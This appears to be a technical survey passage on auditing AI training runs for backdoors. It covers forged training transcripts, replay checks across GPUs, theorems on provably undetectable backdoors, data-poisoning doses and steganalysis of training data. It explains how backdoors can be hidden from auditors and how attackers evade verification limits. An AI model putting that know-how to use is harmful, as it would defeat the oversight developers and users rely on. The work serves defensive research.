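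Replacing a single example was easier. In batches of 100 examples in bfloat16, some forgeries had errors no larger than the noise. At 32-bit precision, the errors ranged from about ten times the noise to nearly 100,000 times, depending on the example and the stage of training. Replacing single examples matters for backdoors, which might depend on only a few of them. However, forging worked best where the model's loss on the example was already low, so the example contributed little to the update. An example that teaches the model something new should be harder to hide, at least at the steps where it has most of its effect.

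An auditor also has to decide how much error to allow. Teodora Baluta and colleagues argued for allowing none, since training is deterministic if the seeds, software and hardware are the same. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that the error fell to zero on the same type of GPU when they switched off the automatic choice of method. Between two different types of GPU, the error was still about 10⁻⁶. An auditor who measured noise of 10⁻⁸ on their own GPU and set the limit there would reject an honest run from the other type, but a looser limit makes forgery easier.

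A forger could avoid this problem by finding a batch with exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues proved that this is impossible for batches of one example in a fully connected classifier, a basic type of neural network. A larger batch of b examples with d numbers each has bd numbers to adjust. In their construction, keeping the gradient the same imposes at most h(d + b) conditions, where h is the width of the first layer. If bd is larger than this, infinitely many altered batches have the same gradient. For example, 32 images of digits, each with 784 pixels, and a layer of 8 units give 25,088 numbers and at most 6,528 conditions. If the layer is at least as wide as the input, h(d + b) is always larger than bd, so the proof doesn't apply. Even when solutions exist, nobody knows an efficient way to find one that consists of valid images, with whole-number brightness values and proper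 labels.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) study how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery. For linear regression and a simple neural network, they prove that this share is at most proportional to the tolerance ε, and at most proportional to ε^d once ε is small enough. In that small range, with d = 10, halving ε divides the bound by about a thousand. For smooth models in general, the bound is proportional to ε^((d − r)/2), where r is the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient. These bounds imply that someone who draws data at random will almost never find a forgery.

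These bounds are consistent with Thudi and colleagues' theorem, which keeps the tolerance fixed while the batch grows. Suppose that updates from single examples typically differ from the average by 0.01, and that the auditor tolerates an error of 10⁻⁶. Thudi and colleagues' inequality then gives no guarantee unless a batch has more than 100 million examples, although a deliberate search could succeed with a much smaller batch.

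Dixit and colleagues also suggest that forged data would have to be unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. I think their bounds don't establish this. A region can be tiny and still contain ordinary-looking data, and in this case it always contains the original example. The bounds also measure volume in a continuous space, so they don't directly apply to language models, whose text consists of separate tokens.

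A more practical defence is to derive the random seed from a hash of the training data. If a developer replaces one example after training, the seed changes, and the recorded starting weights and data order no longer match the declared data. Choi and colleagues therefore say their scheme rules out forging. Another option is a cryptographic proof of the training, such as *zkUnlearner* (2025), which includes defences against two published forging methods.

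### Replay on different chips

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to set the error limit when the auditor and the trainer have different hardware. In its setting, a company sends its model and data to a contractor for fine-tuning and wants to know whether the contractor did the work as specified. Before the job starts, someone runs a short, honest stretch of the training on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. The contractor then trains the model and commits to a series of checkpoints. After that, a random draw decides which intervals the auditors will replay.

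At the end of each replayed interval, the auditors have their own weights and the contractor's. They compute the gradient at both, using the same batch, and compare the two gradients entry by entry. Small, typical and large differences each have their own limit, because a single total could hide a deviation that affected only a few weights.

Su and colleagues tested this on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, while training parts of four models for text and images. Honest training exceeded the measured limits in at most 0.433% of steps. They tripled the limits for practical use, and the wider limits wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals, even when the dataset, GPU or setting differed. In the replayed intervals, the auditors caught every tested deviation, including when contractors skipped a tenth of each batch, calculated at lower precision or altered the input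 data.

In a harder test, a contractor who knew the limits pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as the limits allowed. Without any check, this changed 86% of the targeted answers in Qwen3-4B, a language model, but under OVIG it changed none. A limit on the total distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, also blocked the attack when the auditors checked single steps, but when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, every targeted answer changed. The memorisation test did not reduce the attack's success rate, although Choi and colleagues never intended auditors to use it without replay.

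Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the tampering. In a separate experiment with an image classifier, the contractor changed all ten targeted answers, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

Checking 5% of a run, with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, added 14.3% to the computing required. The million-step run that Su and colleagues modelled would have 500 intervals between checkpoints, and auditors would replay 25 of them. If a contractor tampered with only one interval, there would be a 95% chance that auditors would not replay it. The tampering with the image classifier took only 100 steps for each targeted answer.

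OVIG discourages this gamble by requiring a deposit, about $493 in the example, which the contractor loses if a replay fails. That might deter a contractor who wants to save on computing. But the deposit has to rise with the value of cheating to the contractor. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly failing an honest run, it would have to be about 21 times what a successful backdoor was worth, minus the payment for the job. For a state or a large AI company, no realistic deposit may be enough, in which case the auditor would have to replay much more of the run.

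### An exact replay of a poisoned run

All of these checks depend on the transcript belonging to the model under audit. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could occasionally save signed snapshots of the weights in their memory, which auditors could compare with the transcript. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Even then, replay would not show what else the chips had computed. Auditors might need other evidence for that, such as measurements of the chips' power use.

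Suppose the transcript is genuine and the developer of the arithmetic file followed every rule, including declaring the file accurately. The solutions in the file came from a model that flatters its users. The order of the exercises matches the hash, the model briefly memorizes each batch, and every replayed segment ends at the recorded weights. If the finished model flatters its users, an accurate replay of the whole run will produce a model that does the same.

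Replay can show that the developer used the declared data, but not that the data is free of hidden objectives. OVIG doesn't address hidden objectives, since the company that wants the audit supplies the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues similarly say that their system checks whether a run followed its published plan, not how the scientist arrived at the plan.

A verified transcript does make it easier to examine the data. With it, an auditor can be sure that the declared file is the one used in training and not a decoy. They also have the real weights at each checkpoint, so they don't have to rely on a stand-in model.

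## Which backdoors can be provably hidden

An auditor who has the data, the code and the real weights can still miss a backdoor, such as the rounding error that one supplier's number triggers in the invoice example. Some theorems show that certain backdoors will stay hidden from any realistic test, and others show that certain backdoors can't be hidden that way. These theorems are easy to misread because they concern different tasks, which Kaneko separates.

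| The auditor's task | What success means for the invoices |
|---|---|
| Detect that a backdoor exists | Establish that the model has a hidden behaviour, without necessarily knowing what sets it off |
| Find one trigger | Produce a single invoice that the model rounds wrongly |
| Reconstruct the trigger rule | Tell, for any new invoice, whether the model will round it wrongly |
| Remove the behaviour | Get correct totals on every invoice, even if nobody ever learns about the supplier |

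Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. A single wrongly rounded invoice proves that a backdoor exists, but it doesn't show whether the supplier, the date or the amount triggered it. Someone can also recognise triggers without being able to produce one, just as a website can check a password against a scrambled copy without being able to recover the password from it.

### Models that no efficient test can tell apart

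In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir gave a formal definition of an undetectable backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by changing a few details. It could sell this service to applicants.

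The definition compares an honest training procedure, Train, with a dishonest one, Backdoor, which also produces a key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T that doesn't have the key,

|Pr[T(model from Train) = 1] − Pr[T(model from Backdoor) = 1]|

is negligible. This is the game that Hopper and colleagues used for steganography, with models in place of texts. In the black-box version, the test can only submit inputs and look at the answers. In the white-box version, it also gets every weight.

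The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature lets the holder of a secret key sign a document so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge one. Such signatures exist if one-way functions do, and secure steganography also requires one-way functions. Given such signatures, a developer can add a backdoor to a finished model so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

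Someone who reads the model's weights might well notice this kind of backdoor. The proof does not rule that out, but it does show that they still could not find a trigger. An auditor could therefore know that a model was compromised and be unable to demonstrate it on a single input.

The white-box theorems give a stronger guarantee but apply to far fewer models. One covers random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer. The program draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never adjusts them, so only the output layer learns from the data. The other covers a similar network built from ReLUs, a common type of unit. In both cases, an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the developer's random numbers still has no efficient way to tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

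The first theorem assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers uses the same type of problem. The second theorem assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. In that problem, someone takes a large random network of acquaintances and secretly adds a group of people who all know one another, and the task is to find the group.

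In both white-box cases the developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. The secret enters only through the random numbers that fill the hidden layer, and the dataset doesn't help hide it. These theorems therefore don't show that innocent-looking data could carry an undetectable backdoor into an honest run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet its definition of undetectable, because known statistical methods can detect the traces they leave.

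The lattice-based backdoor also has a weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that anyone can efficiently find small changes to an input that fool the model at least as well as changes made with the key. The key remains undetectable, but it gives its holder no real advantage.

### A newer theorem for deeper networks

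Bogdanov and colleagues proved in July that a different type of backdoor can be hidden in networks with many layers. The developer with the key can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. This could help a harmful input pass for a harmless one. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody without the key can efficiently find any such pair.

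The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer has random weights that training never changes, and it compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that a small change going in can't become a huge change coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Under these conditions, the advantage of any test, even one with unlimited computing power, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer reduces a million numbers to 100, √(m/n) is 1%. Bogdanov and colleagues also demonstrated their backdoor on small pictures of clothing, where the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. √(m/n) is 0.57 in that case, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee, although the backdoor may still be hard to detect in practice.

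Large language models don't meet these conditions, if only because training adjusts their first layer too. Bogdanov and colleagues describe 2024 work that extends white-box backdoors to a class of language models. But the method depends on obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does and is still far too slow for practical use. Even the models without backdoors have to contain obfuscated programs, and it would be strange for an auditor to approve such a model.

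One point from the July theorem matters beyond the class of networks it covers. Honestly built networks of this class also contain pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, but nobody knows where they are. A dishonest developer's advantage is knowing where to find them, having chosen the random numbers, so an auditor who searches the weights for something that shouldn't be there will find almost nothing.

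### When the secret enters only through the labels

The theorem of Kaneko that learning and installing a secret rule are the same problem applies to a developer who has no control over the random numbers. Its definition of poisoning is strict. The rule V gives 1 for a trigger and 0 for any other input, and the developer's data consists of pairs

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}

The inputs must come from the same source as those the backdoor will later operate on. Nothing else in the run, including the code, the starting weights and the random seed, may depend on V. For a language model, the label is in effect the response, which shows the hidden behaviour if the input is a trigger and is a normal answer otherwise.

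Let B be a check of whether the hidden behaviour appears when the trained model receives an input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a rule for recognising triggers. If the model fails to react to 5% of triggers and reacts wrongly to 1% of other inputs, h makes exactly the same mistakes, because it is only the model's behaviour read as a yes or a no. This is why a developer can install only rules that an efficient learner could recover from equally many examples.

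In Kaneko's tests with lists of sixteen numbers, accuracy on the easy and hard rules diverged as the number of examples grew. The table shows accuracy on new lists for Qwen2.5-7B, and the other three models showed the same pattern.

| Trigger examples | Easy rule, developer | Easy rule, auditor | Hard rule, developer | Hard rule, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
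| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

Both rules contain a secret only the developer knows, so secrecy alone doesn't make a rule hard to recover. Kaneko also proves that a secret key doesn't help this kind of developer. An auditor with full access can read a key in the model's input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of the chosen strings, which numbered from one to ten. The developer and the auditor needed almost the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy, however many strings there were. Kaneko then made the auditor's job more realistic by withholding the true labels, so the auditor had to propose likely triggers with an existing search method and label them by watching how the model responded. The auditor needed no extra examples for one or two strings,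 but roughly three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks designed to get past particular detectors. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. The poisoned models followed the secret rules with 79% to 90% accuracy, and the auditor recovered the rules with 80% to 88% accuracy.

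These results are less reassuring for an audit than they look. An auditor who has the finished model already has a working copy of the rule, since they can give the model any input and see what it does. But they don't know which inputs to try or which behaviour to look for. Kaneko suggests that the labelled triggers could come from adversarial testing or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. If one invoice in a billion is a trigger, ordinary testing is unlikely to find one.

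The theorem also doesn't cover developers who use the secret to design or select the inputs, so it doesn't rule out hidden effects like those of subliminal learning. A careful reader is most likely to catch the type of poisoning that the theorem does cover. If the arithmetic file taught the invoice backdoor through its labels, it would contain wrongly rounded invoices, and an auditor who checked every sum would find them.

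### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender could check each input as the model receives it, instead of searching for triggers in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) modeled this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a function f that answers yes or no. A trigger is then drawn at random from that source. The attacker makes a second function, f*, that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

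A defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could also choose the trigger, they could make the original and altered functions look equally normal, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's prospects depend on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. It measures how flexible the class is. If the dimension is d, the defender's best chance of winning is

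max(½, 1 − c × d × ε)

where c stays between two fixed constants. The defender wins by learning. They collect a modest sample of the suspect function's own answers, use it to predict the answer on the input in question, and repeat this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with what the function actually answers, they reject the input. A backdoor that changes very few answers will be missing from most of the samples, so the predictions tend to follow the original function.

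Suppose the VC dimension d is 1,000 and a backdoor changes one answer in a million. The proof by Christiano and colleagues uses samples of about 200,000 answers. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered answer, and with enough repetitions the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. But if a network with 7 billion weights had a VC dimension of 7 billion, the defender would need about two trillion answers per sample for a 99% chance of winning, and the proof would apply only to backdoors that fire on fewer than about one input in ten trillion.

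The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. Some classes, such as decision trees, can be defended without learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that lies many questions deep applies to very few of them, so the defender can reject any input that gets that far. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

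The other extreme is the class of all programs of reasonable size. If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class. In the proof, the attacker writes the altered function directly, so the theorem is a reason to worry about weights that a developer could have edited. It doesn't show that training on any dataset would produce a model so well disguised. Kaneko points out that a developer who can influence the model only through labels doesn't choose the function.

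### Removing a backdoor without finding it

To explain how somebody could remove a backdoor that they can't detect, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are any germs on them. The paper credits this comparison to Or Zamir.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose the arithmetic model adds and subtracts correctly except on an unknown 15% of problems, scattered at random, and a user wants 4,310 + 275. The user picks a random number, say 1,900, and asks the model for 4,310 + 1,900, which is 6,210, and for 275 − 1,900, which is −1,625. The user then asks it to add those two results, which gives 4,585. At least one of the three answers will be wrong at most about 45% of the time, so if the user repeats the procedure with many different random numbers, the most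 common result will almost certainly be right. A wrong answer that a developer had prepared for 4,310 + 275 would have no effect, because the user never asks the model that question.

Goldwasser and colleagues require a cleaned model to be nearly the same whichever model the developer supplied, as long as the supplied model was accurate enough on average. If the cleaned model meets this requirement, the developer can't have hidden much in it. Anyone with fresh examples can easily check the supplied model's average accuracy. The method also assumes that the task's correct answers follow a pattern simple enough for it to exploit.

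They prove this for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a Boolean function with only a few strong components, such as a shallow decision tree. In the linear case, the number of questions the defender needs to get a clean answer for any chosen input doesn't grow with the number of variables, n. Training a new model would take at least on the order of n examples. However, the clean answers lose precision. In the basic version, guaranteeing answers within δ of the clean value requires the original model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, a defender who wants totals correct to within a pound needs a model that is usually correct to within a twentieth of a penny.

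Here the attacker may choose the trigger but not the task, which is a fact about the world, whereas in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the attacker chose the task and the trigger was random. The method needs only the model's answers, so it could work for an auditor who never sees the weights. But nobody has shown that good answers to ordinary questions about medicine or politics follow the kind of pattern the method requires. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real models.

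*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* had already proposed a simpler form of cleaning, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a malicious developer could also defeat it by corrupting the answers for a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs, which would make the average wrong too.

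### How little poison is enough

Backdoors that haven't been proven undetectable can need very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These were meant to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

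The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

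Spot checks are unlikely to catch amounts this small. If the documents in such a corpus average 1,000 tokens, there are 260 million of them, and an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. But the poisoned documents ended in long runs of random tokens, which a simple automatic filter might well catch. The experiments measured how much poison a backdoor needs, not whether the poison could look harmless. Responding to a fixed phrase is a very easy rule to learn, so the result is consistent with Kaneko's theorem.

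More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) also reports that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the dataset, but its backdoor, which affected how a model uses software tools, usually took about a thousand. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting data is added. An auditor who approves a dataset one file at a time could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on several files together.

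### Who chooses the seeds and starting weights

The strongest proofs that backdoors can be hidden assume the developer controls either the model's weights or the random numbers used to produce them. An audit of the data alone checks neither, and replaying the training from tampered starting weights would reproduce the backdoor.

Disclosure of the random numbers isn't enough either, since the white-box theorems hold even when the auditor sees them. The auditor needs to know that the developer didn't choose them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* lists three ways to arrange this:

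- The auditor supplies the random numbers.
- The developer proves that they drew the numbers properly.
- Several independent servers generate the numbers together, in a way that works as long as at least one server is honest.

Seeds derived from a hash of the dataset serve a similar purpose. Even a seed the developer picked is better evidence than a bare list of starting weights, provided that a standard generator turns the seed into the weights. To get weights with a hidden structure, the developer would have to find a seed that produces them, which should be practically impossible with a well-designed generator.

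None of this works directly for fine-tuning, because a backdoor may already be in the existing model's weights. Further training on clean data might not remove it, even if the developer argues that it would. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves an extreme case, in which a developer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. An auditor would probably notice a model that training couldn't change at all. It is an open question whether the white-box backdoors would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

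Ordinary backdoors have survived later clean training in some experiments but not in others. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor from pre-training survived all the later stages of clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. An auditor of the arithmetic run therefore can't assume that the run will remove a backdoor already in the base model. They would need records going back to the base model's random starting weights, or have to treat the base model as a possible source of backdoors.

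Suppose the auditor does have those records and draws the seed after the developer has committed to the data. The developer can then influence the model only through the dataset, unless the declared code builds a secret into the design of the network. Kaneko's theorem limits what the labels can do, but the developer could still use a secret to write or select the inputs. By the closure lemma, if the difference in the file is provably undetectable, a run without the key can't turn it into a measurable difference in the model. If the difference in the file is detectable, an efficient test for it exists, and the auditor has to find that test.

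## Testing the data by itself

The most direct way to test for an unapproved objective is to examine the dataset itself. An auditor who has only the declared dataset can compare it with data they trust, or run a detector trained to recognise hidden messages. Both are forms of steganalysis, a field that developed largely around digital images and has more recently been applied to machine-written text.

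### Comparing two sets of documents

To run a two-sample test like the one that Sen and colleagues gave their auditor Eve, an auditor needs a reference set, such as arithmetic solutions from a developer they trust. Eve's test, maximum mean discrepancy, has a short formula, in which f ranges over a family of functions that each give a document a score:

MMD = max over f of | average f(suspect documents) − average f(reference documents) |

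Nobody has to try the functions one by one. If the family consists of everything that can be built by adding up similarities to chosen documents, within a fixed total size, the answer follows from the similarities alone. Writing k(x, y) for the similarity of two documents,

MMD² = average k(suspect, suspect) + average k(reference, reference) − 2 × average k(suspect, reference)

For example, if the average similarity is 0.32 within the suspect file, 0.30 within the reference set and 0.29 between them, then MMD² is 0.32 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.04. If both sets came from one source, all three averages would be about the same and MMD² would be close to zero.

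To find out whether 0.04 is more than chance would produce, the auditor pools all the documents, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates. Doing this 999 times gives 1,000 values when the real one is included. If the auditor flags the file only when the real value is among the ten largest, the false alarm rate is 1%, whatever the measure of similarity.

The choice of k determines what the test can find. If k compares only how often each word occurs, it treats "7 + 5" and "5 + 7" as the same document, so the test cannot detect a message hidden in the order of the numbers. A richer measure can in principle detect any difference between two sources, but it may need far more documents to do so. It is also slow, since comparing a million documents with another million takes about two trillion similarity calculations, so auditors would usually work with samples.

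### What trained detectors achieve

The alternative is to train a classifier on examples of covers and stegotexts. The classifier scores each new document, and the auditor flags those above some threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Yan and colleagues found 60 such methods for text, of which only five are adaptable to large language models. Most of the experiments use film reviews, tweets or news articles, so little is known about how well the detectors would work on a training file.

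The published accuracy of detectors depends heavily on how the sender hid the message. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compiles results for two early hiding methods that use small neural networks. *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports how eight detectors performed on VAE-Stega, a 2021 method, and on LLsM, a newer one that uses a large language model. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports how existing detectors performed on two methods that stay closer to the model's own probabilities. Random guessing would score 50% in these tests.

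| Hiding method | Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two early neural methods | Range over many detectors | 74% to 99% |
| VAE-Stega | Best of eight in each setting | 93% to 99% |
| LLsM, one known setting | Best of eight in each setting | 71% to 84% |
| LLsM, several settings mixed | Best of eight | 68% |
| Arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping, with GPT-2 | Earlier detectors | Below 75% |
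| The provably secure method of Yan and Murawaki | Two fine-tuned classifiers | About 50% |

The theory predicts the result in the last row if the covers are ordinary output from the same model. Yan and Murawaki also gave a mixture of 250 stegotexts and 250 covers to three people, who also did little better than guessing.

The high figures near the top are less useful for an audit than they look. Yan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the covers are sentences from the original dataset and a language model writes the stegotexts. A classifier can then score well just by telling machine text from human text, which doesn't help with openly synthetic data. Results for arithmetic coding suggest that this difference affects the scores. Several detectors were about 90% accurate on film reviews when VAE-Stega's older generator supplied the probabilities, but detectors struggled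 when GPT-2 did, presumably in part because GPT-2 writes more like a person.

A shorter message does not always make crude methods harder to detect. In the results that Wang and colleagues compiled, one detector's accuracy on one early method rose from 79% to 99% as the message grew from one to three bits per word, but a different detector's accuracy on the other method fell from 97.5% to 93%. The second detector probably did better on shorter messages because a sender who hides one bit per word chooses between very few words, all of which the model rates as highly likely, and the text becomes too predictable. Bai and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Film reviews by people had an average perplexity of 254. Stegotexts made with Huffman coding, which gives likelier words shorter codes,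 had 119, while those made with arithmetic coding had 262, very close to the human figure.

All of these detectors were trained on examples of the method they were looking for. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a benchmark for images, distinguishes this from "zero-day" detection, where the sender uses a method that was absent from the detector's training. An auditor should expect the zero-day case, which is harder, because a developer has no reason to announce the method. The drop to 68% when LLsM's settings were mixed gives some idea of how much worse detection gets when even the settings are unknown. Bai and colleagues got more encouraging results by fine-tuning large language models as detectors. A general detector trained on a mix of sources and methods mostly did better on a dataset absent from its training than earlier detectors that were trained on that dataset.

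### Honest data from an unfamiliar source

A detector can also flag data that hides nothing. In image steganalysis, a classifier trained on photographs from one camera may misjudge photographs from another, a problem researchers call cover-source mismatch. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) lists other causes, including differences in resolution, compression, zooming and filters. A classifier learns from its training examples to distinguish covers (files with nothing hidden) from files with hidden messages, so it may misclassify a cover unlike those examples.

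An auditor could make the same mistake with the arithmetic file. Suppose the auditor's reference solutions come from American textbooks, and the honest developer hired teachers in India. The new solutions might favour different names, units and ways of setting out long division. A two-sample test would correctly detect that the two sets have different sources, but that difference would not be evidence of a hidden training objective.

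Image researchers have tried training a detector on a mixture of sources, or keeping several detectors and using the one whose training data is closest to the suspect images. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the ultimate solution may be to detect the mismatch and then raise an alarm or refuse to give a verdict. But AI developers routinely use files from new suppliers, in new formats or on new subjects, and a test that gives no verdict on such files would leave much of an auditor's work undone.

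An auditor can avoid this problem when the data is synthetic. If the developer declares the model and the prompts, the auditor can run the same model on the same prompts and use the results as the reference set. Any difference beyond chance then needs an explanation. This should work against methods that distort the model's probabilities. It can't detect a perfectly secure method, or a trait that the declared model passes on in all of its output, since the reference set would contain the trait too. The test also can't be used on essays by people or pages from the web, because no one can produce a second sample from exactly the same source.

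### One hundred altered documents in a million

Even a detector with a perfectly matched reference set runs into trouble when altered documents are rare. Suppose a dataset has one million documents, of which a developer has altered 100. The auditor's detector catches 90% of altered documents and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It will flag

- 90% of 100 altered documents, which is 90, and
- 1% of 999,900 honest documents, which is 9,999.

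Of the 10,089 flags, 99.1% are wrong. An auditor checking them in random order would look at about 112 documents for each altered one they found, and would miss the ten altered documents that weren't flagged. For even half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

On a test set with equal numbers of covers and stegotexts, the same detector would be 94.5% accurate, and 99% of its flags would be right. Tang and colleagues used a balanced test set like this. Yan and colleagues point out that accuracy and the other usual measures suit roughly balanced test sets. The proportion of altered documents in a real file is unknown and probably small, so the auditor needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, and must measure the false alarm rate on a very large number of honest documents.

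False flags matter less if the auditor only wants to clean the data. Deleting every flagged document would remove about 1% of the file, including 90 of the 100 altered documents. That might be enough to stop some backdoors. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a filter that reduced 250 poisoned documents to 25 would probably have stopped it. But deletion gives the auditor no grounds for accusing anybody, and the developer may object to losing good data.

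Testing the whole dataset can work even when flags on single documents fail. In an honest file of a million documents, the detector would flag about 10,000, typically give or take 100. The auditor can check whether the total number of flags is too high, regardless of which documents were flagged.

| Altered documents | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Excess over an honest file |
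|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 99% | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 92% | 8.9 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% | 89 standard deviations |

With 1,000 altered documents, nearly every flag is still wrong, but there are far too many flags to be explained by chance. The auditor would know that something was wrong with the file but couldn't confidently identify a single altered document. With 100 altered documents, counting flags would usually miss the problem. If the auditor sets the alarm so that 1% of unaltered files trigger it, this file has only about an 8% chance of triggering it.

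An auditor might still find the hundred poisoned documents by looking for something they have in common. A model can learn a fixed trigger phrase only if it appears in many of them. If a phrase occurs once in a million documents of clean text, a file that contains it a hundred times stands out, even if each document looks ordinary. The auditor would have to search all phrases and correct for the number searched, because a file of this size will contain a few surprising repetitions by chance.

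Whole-dataset tests work best when a faint signal runs through every document. Suppose the auditor can calculate a score that averages one hundredth of a standard deviation higher in the suspect file than in the reference set. Using that score to classify single documents would give 50.2% accuracy, which is useless. With a million documents in each set, though, the difference between the averages would be about seven times what chance typically produces. This is encouraging for cases like the number lists in subliminal learning, where a biased teacher model writes every example, but the auditor must still know which score to calculate.

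The sensitivity of these tests also makes cover-source mismatch worse. Suppose the developer's unaltered documents have a false alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, perhaps because the teachers write slightly longer sentences. The file then yields 11,000 flags, ten standard deviations above the expected 10,000, and looks as if it contained more than 1,100 altered documents. Few detectors have a false alarm rate known to within a tenth of a percentage point on unfamiliar data. More documents would not help, because they make a harmless difference as easy to detect as tampering.

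### The square-root law

Testing a whole dataset together limits how much a developer can hide with an imperfect method. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) reports that a sender who transmits n images must keep the total message length proportional to √n, or an inspector will catch them with near certainty as n grows. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example that a sender with four times as much cover material can hide only twice as much at the same risk of detection.

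A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the sender hides r bits in each document. For small r, the relative entropy between covers and stegotexts is usually about c × r², where c is a constant. It is zero when r is zero and can never be negative, so it starts out flat and then curves upwards. For n independent documents the leaks add up to n × c × r². To keep that total below a limit ε, and so keep the protection of Cachin's bound, the sender needs

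r ≤ √(ε / (c × n)), and therefore a total message of n × r ≤ √(ε × n / c)

With c = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a developer could hide 100 bits in 10,000 documents, or 0.01 bits per document. A million documents, a hundred times as many, would hold only ten times as many bits (1,000, or 0.001 bits per document).

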